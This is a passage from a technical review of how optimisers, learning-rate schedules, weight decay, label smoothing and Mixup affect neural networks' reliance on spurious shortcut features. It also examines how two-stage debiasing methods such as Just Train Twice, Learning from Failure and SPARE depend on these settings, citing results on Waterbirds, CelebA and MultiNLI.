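Gradient descent learns these directions one after another. With two layers, the gradient on each layer is proportional to the other layer's weights, so a direction grows at a rate proportional to both its strength and its current size. When the initial weights are small, the strongest direction grows first while the others stay close to zero. The time to learn a direction is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, so a direction of strength 1 takes about four times as long as one of strength 4.

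Spectral descent removes both factors from the growth rate. Each layer's weight in every unfinished direction grows at the same constant speed, so after time t (the learning rate times the number of steps), the network's weight in a direction of strength s is

min(t², s)

At t = 1, the directions of strength 1 and 4 have both reached 1, so the weaker one is complete. The stronger one is complete at t = 2. Sign descent follows exactly the same path in a simplified linear network with diagonal weight matrices, which suggests that Adam also loses the one-at-a-time order.

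To see whether this affects shortcuts, *To Use or not to Use Muon* adds one bright pixel, whose position depends on the digit, to each image of a handwritten digit. The digit is the core feature and the pixel is the shortcut. Both always agree with the label in training, so the data alone don't favour the digit. The experiment includes a learning-rate search for all three optimisers.

At the default pixel intensity, the SGD network relied almost entirely on the digit until late in training, while the Muon network began using the pixel much earlier. After training, when tested on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. SGD also reached a higher peak accuracy than Adam or Muon on images without the pixel. At higher pixel intensities, however, SGD did worse than Muon.

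The same pattern appeared when only 90% or 95% of training images contained the pixel. SGD did best on the conflicting images when the pixel was faint, but a brighter pixel harmed it more than it harmed the other two optimisers. These comparisons use each network's peak accuracy during training, and finding that peak requires test images in which the pixel is absent or misleading.

This explains how the two papers can reach opposite conclusions about simplicity bias. A dim pixel is like the last row of the four-point table, where SGD learns the core feature first and equalising the steps helps the shortcut catch up. The Dominoes digits and the single-bit shortcut are like the first row. An optimiser's effect on shortcut reliance therefore depends on whether the shortcut or the core feature is easier to learn, and in most benchmarks researchers have made the shortcut easier.

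Linear classifiers fitted to the last hidden layer predicted both the digit and the pixel perfectly, whether the network was trained with SGD or Muon. So in this task, the network represented both features under either optimiser, and the optimiser only changed how much weight the predictions gave to each. The Dominoes accuracies after refitting suggest that the optimiser can also change the representation when the core features are harder.

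The case for SGD is weaker in transformers, the networks behind language models. *To Use or not to Use Muon* trained a small transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of various sizes. SGD generalised to a step size missing from the training data, and Muon did not. But SGD also failed when the setup included cross-entropy loss, layer normalisation or feed-forward layers, all of which are standard in language models.

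### Corruption is a different test

Muon looks better in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They trained two image networks on ImageNet and two GPT-2 language models on web text, tuning the learning rate and schedule separately for each optimiser. They tested the image networks on 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, and the language models on text with typing errors. Muon had the best average result for all four models, although SGD did slightly better on two of the four families of corruption with the smaller image network, ResNet-18.

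This doesn't show that Muon resists shortcuts, because blur and typing errors make the input harder to read without adding a cue that was correlated with the label during training. A network could recognise birds in blurred photographs and still rely on the water behind them.

The results also complicate the idea that Adam learns richer features than SGD. On corrupted images, ResNet-18 did better when trained with SGD, while ViT-S, an image transformer, did better with Adam. Ruan and colleagues also measured the effective rank of each layer's outputs, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use. In ViT-S, the average over layers was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. By this measure, Adam's features were the least varied, even though ViT-S did better on corrupted images with Adam than with SGD.

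### Does the optimiser make memorising cheaper?

How easily a large network can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut depends on which measure of weight size its optimiser implicitly keeps small. Gradient descent keeps the sum of squared weights small for a given margin. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a proof that, for linear classifiers, Adam instead favours the solution whose largest weight is smallest.

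This difference can determine whether the shortcut wins. In the earlier example with 100 training points, each with a private coordinate of size 10, gradient descent's long-run solution for 5 minority points misclassified every new minority point. The solution whose largest weight is as small as possible gives a weight of 1/11 to the core feature and to each of the 100 private coordinates, and zero to the shortcut. It classifies all new majority and minority points correctly, with a margin of 0.09.

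The shortcut loses its advantage because only the largest weight counts. Once the classifier has used a weight of 1/11 to memorise one point, it can memorise the other 99 without increasing the largest weight. Using the shortcut to reduce the weights that memorise the majority therefore brings no benefit, and any weight on the shortcut would lower the minority margins. However, this result depends on every point having its own coordinate. A rotation that mixed the coordinates would leave gradient descent's predictions unchanged but could change Adam's.

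The arrangement of the memorised details matters in a different way for spectral descent. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, study matrix inputs that contain a signal shared across examples and a detail unique to each one. Some training labels are wrong, and a classifier can fit these only by memorising the details. They call the details "shortcuts" in a different sense from this report, because the details don't correlate with the label and are useless on new examples.

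A single altered pixel in each image illustrates the two arrangements being compared. If the pixel is always in the same column, the details share a direction, and if it can be anywhere, they are dispersed over many directions. Spectral descent gives each direction in its update equal strength, so details that share a direction also share the strength of that one direction, while 100 dispersed details can get 100 times as much in total.

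In a simulation with 100 examples, 45% of them mislabelled, spectral descent classified new examples almost perfectly when the details shared a direction, while gradient descent was close to chance. With dispersed details of the same strength, gradient descent did much better than spectral descent. But Braun and colleagues show theoretically that gradient descent keeps this advantage only while the dispersed details are weak enough. When they are very strong, gradient descent falls to chance and spectral descent does better.

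Nobody seems to have measured which arrangement is closer to the details of real minority images, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, so the theory can't predict whether Muon would make memorising them easier or harder. Braun and colleagues show that a single step of spectral descent can fit all the training labels and still generalise better than the solution it reaches after long training, so the answer may depend on when training stops.

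### Adam's preference depends on the learning-rate schedule

Even Adam's preference for a small largest weight isn't a fixed property of the optimiser. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, prove that in deep networks it depends on how quickly the learning rate falls during training. They study rates proportional to t^α, where t is the training time and a more negative α means a faster fall. For networks with three layers and no bias terms, the cases are:

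- If α is below −2/3, Adam favours a small largest weight, as sign descent does.
- If α is between −2/3 and −1/6, it does so under an extra condition on how the gradients settle.
- If α is above −1/6, which includes a constant learning rate, linear networks have no fixed margin preference of the usual kind.

The cause is Adam's running average of past gradients, r. When the learning rate stays high, the loss falls so fast that old, large gradients dominate r. The relative sizes of r for different weights then stop changing, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with a separate, fixed learning rate for each weight. Those rates depend on the path training took, so two runs on the same data can settle on different solutions just because their initial weights differed.

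The private-coordinate example avoids this problem at a constant learning rate because it has only one layer, but its conclusion may not hold for deep networks. Gronich and Vardi did not study shortcuts, and their theorems describe the limit of very long training. But with Adam's usual settings, r averages over only about the last 1,000 steps, so old gradients could begin to dominate within an ordinary training run if the loss falls fast enough.

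## Do weight decay, training length and other regularisers matter as much?

Weight decay, batch size and momentum can change a network's reliance on a shortcut about as much as the learning rate does, at least when training starts from random weights. In pretrained networks, moderate changes in weight decay matter less, and strong weight decay can make ordinary training worse. Early stopping and strong weight decay help most when the training method gives minority examples extra weight.

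### Making it harder to memorise the exceptions

Memorising minority examples requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises, and early stopping leaves less time for it. Both therefore keep the loss on minority examples high. But if these examples are 5% of the data, their high loss has little effect on the average. Preventing memorisation should therefore push a network towards the core feature only if minority examples count for enough in the training objective.

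The earlier example with private coordinates and 5 minority points shows this exactly. The table shows whether the classifier gets new minority points right under the ordinary average loss and under a loss that gives the two groups equal total weight.

| | Ordinary loss | Equal group weights |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | wrong | right |
| After very long training, no weight decay | wrong | wrong |
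| After full training, weight decay above about 2 | wrong | right |

With equal group weights, the margin on new minority points rises at first, because the two groups' pulls on the shortcut cancel while both push the core weight up. Later the classifier memorises the minority points, and the weights drift towards the max-margin solution, which is the same for both objectives. Early stopping or strong weight decay prevents this. With the ordinary loss, the classifier gets new minority points wrong at every stopping time and every strength of weight decay. (The threshold of 2 is far above customary values, but it depends on the size of the private coordinates.)

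### Group-robust training needs early stopping or strong weight decay

Sagawa and colleagues found this dependence when they introduced group DRO, which targets the group with the highest loss. A network that can fit every training example soon has a low loss on all groups, so group DRO has little left to correct, even if the network does badly on new minority examples. In their experiments, group DRO failed in such networks at ordinary regularisation, but much stronger weight decay or early stopping raised its worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

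Izmailov and colleagues later measured the effect of early stopping on three methods that favour smaller groups or classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) at the end of training and then at the best checkpoint.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 68.5 / 90.7 | 66.3 / 90.6 | 70.6 / 80.4 |
| Sampling groups equally | 67.7 / 77.4 | 49.1 / 83.7 | 73.5 / 74.7 |
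| Sampling classes equally | 65.4 / 74.5 | 46.1 / 76.8 | 63.4 / 78.9 |

Standard training, which uses no correction, reached 68.9% on Waterbirds, so none of the three methods did better than it by the end of training. The max-margin account predicts this for networks that fit all their training data.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit for group DRO, because Izmailov and colleagues chose its other settings by validation accuracy with early stopping. They also chose the best checkpoint by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels.

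Early stopping mostly changed the last layer. With the last layer refitted, the group DRO networks on Waterbirds reached 88.2% without early stopping and 89.9% with it. On CelebA the figures were 90.4% and 91.1%. The fully trained networks therefore kept most of what they had learned about the core feature, but their last layers used it badly.

### Weight decay can preserve a shortcut

In ordinary training, weight decay can increase reliance on the shortcut. The next table shows the classifier that minimises cross-entropy plus weight decay in the four-point model, with B = 2 and a minority share of 0.05.

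| Weight decay | Core contribution, u | Shortcut contribution, Bv | Minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Without weight decay, u would keep growing, and the shortcut would eventually become useless. Weight decay stops this growth, so the shortcut can still reduce the loss on majority examples. At a weight decay of 0.1, the classifier gets every minority example wrong. This problem disappears if the objective weights the two groups equally, because v is then zero at every weight decay strength.

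*Complexity Matters* similarly explains why shortcuts persist. The shortcut's optimal contribution falls to zero only as the core feature's contribution grows without limit, which never happens in practice. In the paper's experiments on bit data with a strong correlation, the shortcut persisted through long training even when the loss included a regularisation term.

### Sweeps on pretrained networks

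Izmailov and colleagues tried seven strengths of weight decay, from 0 to 0.01, on image networks pretrained on ImageNet. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest after last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds, some weight decay also helped before retraining, but zero was close to the best setting afterwards. Weight decay improved the features only on FMOW, a set of satellite images labelled by land use and grouped by world region.

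More weight decay does not always improve the network's own predictions on these datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues increased it tenfold on Waterbirds, and it did not help. The best weight decay can evidently depend on the rest of the setup.

The results for BERT on MultiNLI cover a wider range. The last column shows how well a refitted last layer could detect the shortcut, a negation word, in the group where it did worst. All figures are percentages.

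| Weight decay | Worst group | Worst group, refitted | Average accuracy | Shortcut, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 83.6 |
| 1 | 63.2 | 74.6 | 81.4 | 90.1 |
| 3 | 43.0 | 66.0 | 74.5 | 94.4 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 39.9 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 46.4 | 53.0 |

As weight decay increased from 0 to 3, the network became worse at the task, but the shortcut became easier to detect. Weight decay removed the more complex information first. At a weight decay of 10, refitted accuracy was only slightly above the 37.4% that BERT reaches with no training on the task.

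Part of this damage probably comes from erasing the pretraining, because weight decay pulls the weights towards zero and not towards their pretrained values. If nothing opposed it, a weight decay of 1 would shrink the pretrained weights to about 72% of their original size over this training run. A value of 3 would leave about 38%, and a value of 10 about 4%. (This assumes that the learning rate falls linearly from 0.00001 to zero over five passes in batches of 16.)

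### A penalty that cannot tell features apart

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, make the general argument against relying on weight decay. They study methods in which someone marks the irrelevant parts of each input, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. The oldest of these methods, Right for the Right Reasons, minimises the sum of three terms:

- the ordinary classification loss
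- λ times the squared gradient of the output with respect to the marked parts of the input
- β times the squared length of the weights

The gradient term makes the output insensitive to small changes in the marked region, but it controls the gradient only at the training examples. In a highly nonlinear network, the gradient can be close to zero at a training example and large for a slightly different tag. A large β helps because it shrinks the weights, which makes the network smoother, so its gradients change less between inputs.

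Ghitu and colleagues argue that the method needs heavy weight decay to suppress shortcuts, which also significantly hampers learning from core features because the penalty applies to all weights alike. In the MultiNLI results above, weight decay even harmed the core feature more than the shortcut.

Their own method drops the weight penalty and instead penalises the largest gradient that small changes to the marked parts of the example can produce. They report accuracy about 6 points higher on average than with earlier methods. This supports aiming the penalty at the shortcut, although it doesn't isolate the effect of removing weight decay. The method also requires knowing where the shortcut is.

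### Label smoothing and Mixup

Two other common regularisers change the labels. Label smoothing replaces a 100% certain label with a softer one, such as 95% for the correct class and 5% for the other. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two inputs, with their labels averaged in the same proportions. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) prove in *For Better or For Worse?* that either one can make a linear classifier rely entirely on a shortcut.

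Their data have a low-variance feature, such as a background that looks the same throughout a class, and a high-variance feature, such as the object. The theorem for weight decay assumes that the object separates the classes by a wider margin than the background does in every example. Under this assumption, the weight decay and max-margin solutions both put at least half of their squared weight on the object. With label smoothing, the total weight on the object is at most proportional to the variance of the background within a class, so it goes to zero as the backgrounds become more uniform. The same holds for Mixup with any symmetric choice of mixing proportions, as long as it mixes some examples.

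A two-coordinate example shows why. The background coordinate always equals the label y, and the object coordinate is 2y or 4y equally often. The max-margin solution gives the background a weight of 0.2 and the object a weight of 0.4. If the background is reversed at test time, all margins are still at least 0.6.

With 95% labels, however, the loss of each example is lowest at a margin of 2.94 and rises at higher margins. A weight of 2.94 on the background alone gives every example this margin. Any weight on the object would make the margins unequal, because the object coordinate varies. The best classifier therefore ignores the object and gets every example wrong when the background is reversed.

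The same preference for equal margins can also help, and Puli and colleagues built their margin-control losses on it. In the four-point model, the core feature always has the same relation to the label, while the shortcut sometimes points to the wrong label. Label smoothing then gives u = 2.94 and v = 0, which is the ideal classifier. So the effect of label smoothing depends on which feature gives more uniform margins. Each minority example makes the shortcut's margins less uniform, and Chidambaram and Ge's motivating case has no minority examples.

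In one set of experiments, models trained with label smoothing or Mixup failed to generalise at every regularisation strength used in practice, while models given standard training with weight decay succeeded. The experiments used image benchmarks with added shortcuts, some artificial and others backgrounds that correlated with the class.

Izmailov and colleagues found more mixed results for Mixup after refitting the last layer. It helped on Waterbirds and CelebA, but on FMOW it reduced worst-group accuracy from 42% without augmentation to 30%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a network can contain a feature that its original last layer ignores.

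They also found that Random Erasing, which covers a random rectangle of each image, reduced refitted accuracy on Waterbirds. They argue that this happens because a rectangle can hide a whole bird but rarely a whole background. The evidence for this is thin, because a refitted layer recognised the background with 91.8% worst-group accuracy after Random Erasing and 91.4% without augmentation, a difference within the variation between runs.

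### The learning rate against its rivals

The most direct comparison comes from Barsbey and colleagues, who varied one setting at a time while training ResNet18 from random weights. Besides the settings already discussed, they tested three others:

- An L1 penalty, the same penalty on absolute weight size that Deep Feature Reweighting applies to its new last layer. (The L2 penalty in the table is weight decay.)
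- Focal loss, which reduces the loss on examples the network already classifies confidently, so the hard ones count for more.
- ASAM, a form of sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small change to them.

The table gives the lowest and highest unbiased test accuracy, in per cent, over the range of each setting.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
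|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2 | 24.3–47.5 | 88.1–96.4 |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3 | 26.0–46.2 | 85.4–96.6 |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2 | 25.9–46.4 | 85.6–95.7 |
| L1 penalty | 72.9–90.3 | 24.7–46.1 | 87.6–95.9 |
| L2 penalty | 71.7–89.7 | 24.2–47.1 | 86.8–97.1 |
| Focal loss | 68.2–91.8 | 25.9–40.4 | 85.0–95.9 |
| ASAM | 68.7–91.0 | 26.3–34.1 | 85.7–95.8 |
| High learning rate with L2 | 92.2–94.3 | 46.9–48.3 | 96.7–97.8 |

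The best results for single settings are nearly tied on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST. On Double MNIST, the L2 penalty and batch size did slightly better than the learning rate. The methods differ clearly only on MNIST-CIFAR, where focal loss is about 7 points behind the learning rate and ASAM about 13.

Barsbey and colleagues base their case for high learning rates on accuracy, on how much accuracy a network keeps when some of its units are removed (its compressibility), and on how selectively its units respond to the correct class. High learning rates did reasonably well on all three measures, whereas small batches, for example, gave less compressible networks. Compressibility is useful but has no direct bearing on shortcuts. On selectivity, the best L1 and L2 results were well above the best learning-rate results on all three datasets.

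Several of these settings may work partly by changing the effective step size. With a steady gradient, momentum μ multiplies the step by 1/(1 − μ), so raising μ from 0.1 to 0.99 makes the step 90 times as large. The batch sizes apparently ranged from 100 down to 3, a reduction that raises the ratio of learning rate to batch size 33-fold.

Weight decay can act like a higher learning rate in ResNet18, because this network normalises the outputs of its convolutional layers. Halving the weights of such a layer leaves its normalised output the same but doubles the gradient, so a step at the same learning rate changes the weights four times as much relative to their size. The near-tie may therefore reflect one underlying influence more than several independent ones.

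### Why the studies disagree about weight decay

Changing the L2 penalty changed accuracy by 18 points in Barsbey and colleagues' Colored MNIST experiments, while accuracy varied by only about 5 points across the CelebA sweep by Izmailov and colleagues. The CelebA networks started with useful pretrained features and trained for 20 passes through the data. Barsbey and colleagues started from random weights and generally stopped when the network classified every training example correctly. They also tested L2 penalties up to 0.05 on Colored MNIST, five times the highest value in the CelebA sweep. They report unbiased accuracy, while Izmailov and colleagues report worst-group accuracy.

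Weight decay values are hard to compare across studies because how much the weights shrink at each step also depends on the learning rate. A value of 1 in the MultiNLI experiments shrinks the weights by at most 0.001% per step, while a value a hundred times smaller, 0.01, in the image experiments shrinks them by up to 0.003%.

Combining a high learning rate with an L2 penalty gave the best accuracy on all three of Barsbey and colleagues' datasets, 0.8 to 2 points above the learning rate alone. The penalties in these combined runs were at most 0.001 on the two digit datasets and 0.0001 on MNIST-CIFAR, much smaller than the strongest ones tested alone. In these ranges, even the least helpful penalty lowered accuracy by less than 1 point compared with the best learning rate alone.

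## Which methods assume a fixed default, and what happens when it moves?

Several methods use the behaviour of a first network to infer which training examples are minority examples, and all of them need that network to follow the shortcut. If a higher learning rate makes the network rely less on the shortcut, such a method can correct the wrong examples. Researchers already tune the first network so that its errors help identify minority examples, but this usually takes validation examples with known groups.

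### Using the first network's errors

*Just Train Twice*, the method of Liu and colleagues, has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for T passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong. These form the error set.
3. Train a new network on data in which every example from the error set appears λ times and every other example appears once.

The table gives the worst-group accuracies (%) that Liu and colleagues report. All the methods except group DRO use group labels only to choose their settings.

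| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

A made-up example shows how a change in the default could undo the gain. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples are minority examples. If the first network follows the shortcut, it gets exactly those 50 wrong. With λ = 20, they count as 1,000 examples against 950 majority ones, so the minority share rises from 0.05 to 0.51.

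Now suppose a higher learning rate leads the first network to get 40 of the 50 minority examples right and 30 majority examples wrong. The error set then holds 10 minority examples out of 40, and the same λ raises the minority share only to 0.14. Increasing λ can't raise that share above 0.25, the minority's share of the error set.

How much this matters depends on why the first network got those 40 examples right. If it recognises the core feature, it will probably do well on new minority examples too, so there is less to correct. If it has memorised the 40, it will still fail on new ones, but the error set won't include the examples needed to correct this. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues, for example, fitted every training image, so its error set would be empty and the second round would repeat standard training.

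Liu and colleagues limit T to prevent this. On Waterbirds, they varied T from 20 to 100 passes. The final network's worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60, and lower outside that range.

They also tried updating the error set during the second round with the current network's errors. After they retuned the other settings, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 passes and 72.1% with one every 20, compared with 88.6% with one every 50. The network supplying the new errors had already trained on upweighted data, so it presumably relied less on the shortcut. This is close to the situation in the example, although the frequent changes to the training data could also have caused the drop.

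### What the error sets contain

The error sets in these experiments were not mostly minority examples. From the rates that Liu and colleagues report for Waterbirds, the set had about 263 images:

- 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land
- about 70 of the 184 landbirds on water
- about 139 waterbirds on water
- about 4 landbirds on land

More than half were therefore majority examples. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network missed so many waterbirds on water because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, whereas swapping every image in the set for a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. The method evidently depends more on a suitable mix of groups than on the particular images in the error set. With λ = 100, the error set's mix raises the minority share to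 about 0.39.

On CivilComments, the first network seems not to have learned the shortcut. For all eight identities, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, while non-toxic comments that mention an identity were less than a tenth as common. The network had apparently classified almost every comment as non-toxic, so upweighting its errors mainly corrects the class imbalance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the classes alone does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. The 12-point gain is therefore little evidence that default training learns the shortcut first.

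### Making the first network biased on purpose

*Learning from Failure* doesn't leave the first network's bias to default training. Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side and give the first one a different loss, called generalised cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q)/q

Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by p^q, so an example that the network gets confidently wrong has little influence. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

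This weakens the same pull from confident errors that Barsbey and colleagues credit for the benefit of high learning rates. In the four-point model, with the core weight still near zero, the two groups' pulls on the shortcut balance when its contribution to the output reaches

log((1 − ρ)/ρ) / (1 − q)

For a minority share of 0.05, that is 2.9 with cross-entropy and 9.8 with the q = 0.7 that Nam and colleagues used. The first network can therefore rely on the shortcut more than three times as strongly as it could with cross-entropy before the minority examples stop it.

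The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, weighting each example by the first network's loss on it divided by the sum of both networks' losses. If the first network's loss is 3 and the second's is 1, the weight is 0.75. On majority examples, the first network's loss soon becomes small, and so does the weight.

On Colored MNIST, this raised unbiased accuracy from 77.6% to 85.4% with a minority share of 0.05, and from 35.3% to 63.4% with a share of 0.005.

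The method still needs the shortcut to be easier to learn than the core feature. Nam and colleagues tested this by swapping the roles of digit and colour. With the digit as the label and a minority share of 0.01, the colour shortcut reduced unbiased accuracy to 50.3%, from 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. With the colour as the label, the digit did no harm, and accuracy was 99.97%. In that case, the losses on majority and minority examples were almost indistinguishable during training, so the method couldn't have used them to tell the groups apart, but no correction was needed.

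### Separating groups by early outputs

SPARE, the method of Yang and colleagues, relies only on the order of learning. It clusters the network's outputs within each class during the first few passes through the data, then trains with higher sampling rates for examples in smaller clusters. Yang and colleagues argue that methods based on errors often mistake minority examples for majority ones. Such methods then have to heavily upweight the few minority examples they find, which can strengthen milder shortcuts within that small set.

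In their theorem, the gap between the groups' outputs grows in proportion to the learning rate η times the number of steps. The theorem guarantees that this gap separates the groups for a number of steps proportional to 1/√η. Quadrupling the learning rate halves the guaranteed period but doubles the gap at its end. A higher rate therefore leaves less time to find the groups but doesn't make them harder to tell apart.

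SPARE's assumption is the safest of the four because networks trained at high learning rates also rely on the shortcut at first. However, a method that first checks the network's outputs after a full pass through the data could miss part of this early period. Barsbey and colleagues saw a unit's reliance on colour reset within the first 50 steps, while one pass through Colored MNIST takes 600 steps with batches of 100.

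### Using predictions as a stand-in for the shortcut

*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses all of the first network's predictions, not just its errors. It treats a prediction of "waterbird" as a sign that the picture contains water. Training then pulls the second network's internal representations of two images together if they show the same class but received different predictions from the first network, and pushes them apart if they show different classes but received the same prediction.

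Zhang and colleagues report that the first network's predictions matched the background on Waterbirds 94.7% of the time. On the skewed training images, a perfect bird classifier would match the background 95% of the time, so this figure alone would not be enough to conclude that the network follows the background.

They also tested how much the quality of the stand-in matters, using a five-class Colored MNIST with a minority share of 0.005. They started with the true colour labels and replaced each one at random with a given probability. The table shows the final networks' worst-group accuracy (%).

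| Probability of replacement | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 78.4 | 70.2 | 53.8 | 43.6 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 80.6 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 53.2 |

*Just Train Twice* loses 8 points at a 1% error rate because the errors add more false exceptions than there are real ones. This is the most direct evidence of what happens when the first network stops tracking the shortcut. Even with these errors, the method did much better than standard training, which had a worst-group accuracy of 0.0% on this dataset. Randomly replacing predictions also only roughly imitates a higher learning rate, which would change them more systematically.

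### First networks tuned to fail

These methods rarely train the first network with default settings. The next table lists the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes, in that order. The settings for standard training come from Liu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice, first network | Correct-N-Contrast, first network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.001, 0.0001, up to 300 | 0.00001, 1, 60 | 0.001, 1, 300 |
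| CelebA | 0.0001, 0.0001, up to 50 | 0.00001, 0.1, 1 | 0.0001, 0.1, 50 |
| CivilComments | 0.00001, 0.01, up to 5 | 0.00001, 0.01, 2 | 0.00001, 0.01, 2 |

These changes all make it harder for the first network to fit the exceptions to the shortcut. On Waterbirds, after accounting for the learning rate, weight decay shrinks the weights 100 times as much per step in *Just Train Twice* as in standard training, and 10,000 times as much in Correct-N-Contrast. On CivilComments, both methods trained the first network with SGD and the final one with AdamW. SGD usually takes much smaller steps than AdamW at the same learning rate.

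Zhang and colleagues state that they wanted a first network that had learned the shortcut well, so they trained several candidates and chose the one with the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy on validation data.

In *Just Train Twice*, both networks share the same settings, except for the number of passes and, on text, the optimiser. A user who raises the learning rate to improve the final network therefore also changes the first network's error set, unless they tune the two networks separately.

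### How sensitive are the methods to their settings?

In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) compared seven correction methods with standard training. On each dataset, they used the same network for every method and tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each, including standard training. In one of the datasets, Biased MNIST, each image has a digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven other properties, such as the background colour and the shapes in the other cells, each agree with the label in 70% of training images.

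On this dataset, all but one of the methods did best at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.00001, and unbiased accuracy fell sharply at other values. The learning-rate plots cover only 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, so a rate above 0.001 might have done better. The plots come from single runs. They also can't show that a change in the first network's bias caused the drops, because standard training and methods with no such network were just as sensitive. A rate that is too low may instead leave the final network undertrained.

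The results for *Learning from Failure* depended strongly on the dataset. The next table gives unbiased accuracy (%) after tuning.

| Method | CelebA | Biased MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.3 | 42.0 |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8 | 56.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6 | 41.3 |

*Learning from Failure* was the best of the eight procedures on Biased MNIST and the worst on CelebA, where Shrestha and colleagues could not replicate its published results. With the original q = 0.7, CelebA accuracy was 86% on blond men but low on the other groups. The best value was q = 0.1, which makes the first network's loss close to ordinary cross-entropy and so nearly removes the method's deliberate bias. Even then, it did slightly worse than tuned standard training.

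### Two recommendations

From the large effect of the learning rate on ordinary training, Barsbey and colleagues draw two recommendations:

- A method that relies on the default behaviour of networks should take into account that this behaviour varies with the learning rate and other settings. They name *Learning from Failure* and *Just Train Twice* as examples.
- Anyone who proposes a new correction method should consider comparing it with standard training at a large learning rate.

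There is a good case for a stronger baseline, but results on the usual benchmarks favour a well-tuned learning rate over a large one. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues found that *Just Train Twice* beat their standard training by 14.1 points. Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely and reached 85.5% with standard training, which reduces the gap to 1.2 points. Their best learning rate was the middle of the three they tried. On MultiNLI, *Just Train Twice* still beats their tuned baseline by about 5 points. These comparisons are across studies, so small differences mean little.

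Whether a high learning rate can replace a correction method also depends on the network. On Colored MNIST with a minority share of 0.025, ordinary training of a ResNet18 reached 91.5% at its best learning rate. *Learning from Failure* reached only 85.4% in Nam and colleagues' experiments, even though their minority share was twice as large. But a fully connected network reached at most 76.1% across all learning rates, below the 80.5% that *Learning from Failure* achieved with a minority share of 0.02. The two studies used different training settings, so a fair test would run the method and a tuned baseline on the same network.

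### Choosing settings without group labels

Defenders of two-network methods have a good reply to the first recommendation. The methods need only one ordinary setting that produces a network that follows the shortcut, and they can use it for the first network whatever the final network requires. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem partly supports this reply, because it shows that the shortcut dominates at very low learning rates, and *Just Train Twice* uses low rates on the image datasets.

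That setting is hard to find. Liu and colleagues compared choosing a network's settings by average validation accuracy with choosing them by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy (%) for each choice.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
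| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Without group labels, both methods lost more than they had gained over standard training in the first table, although that baseline had group labels. Puli and colleagues made a fairer comparison, in which no method had group labels for tuning, and *Just Train Twice* beat standard training only on Waterbirds.

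Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the first network's training settings. Liu and colleagues found that selecting by it typically leads to weaker weight decay and more passes over the training data. Both help the first network fit its minority examples, which then disappear from the error set.

The number of labelled examples can be small. *Just Train Twice* kept its full accuracy on Waterbirds with 119 validation images, although accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, 993 images were enough. But labelling even a few images by group requires knowing the shortcut, as Deep Feature Reweighting does, and a user could apply the labels to that method instead.

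SPARE comes closest to avoiding this requirement. Yang and colleagues applied it to Restricted ImageNet, which had no known shortcut and no group labels for tuning. They report that it found a shortcut and raised accuracy on minority groups by up to 23.2% more than other methods that infer groups.
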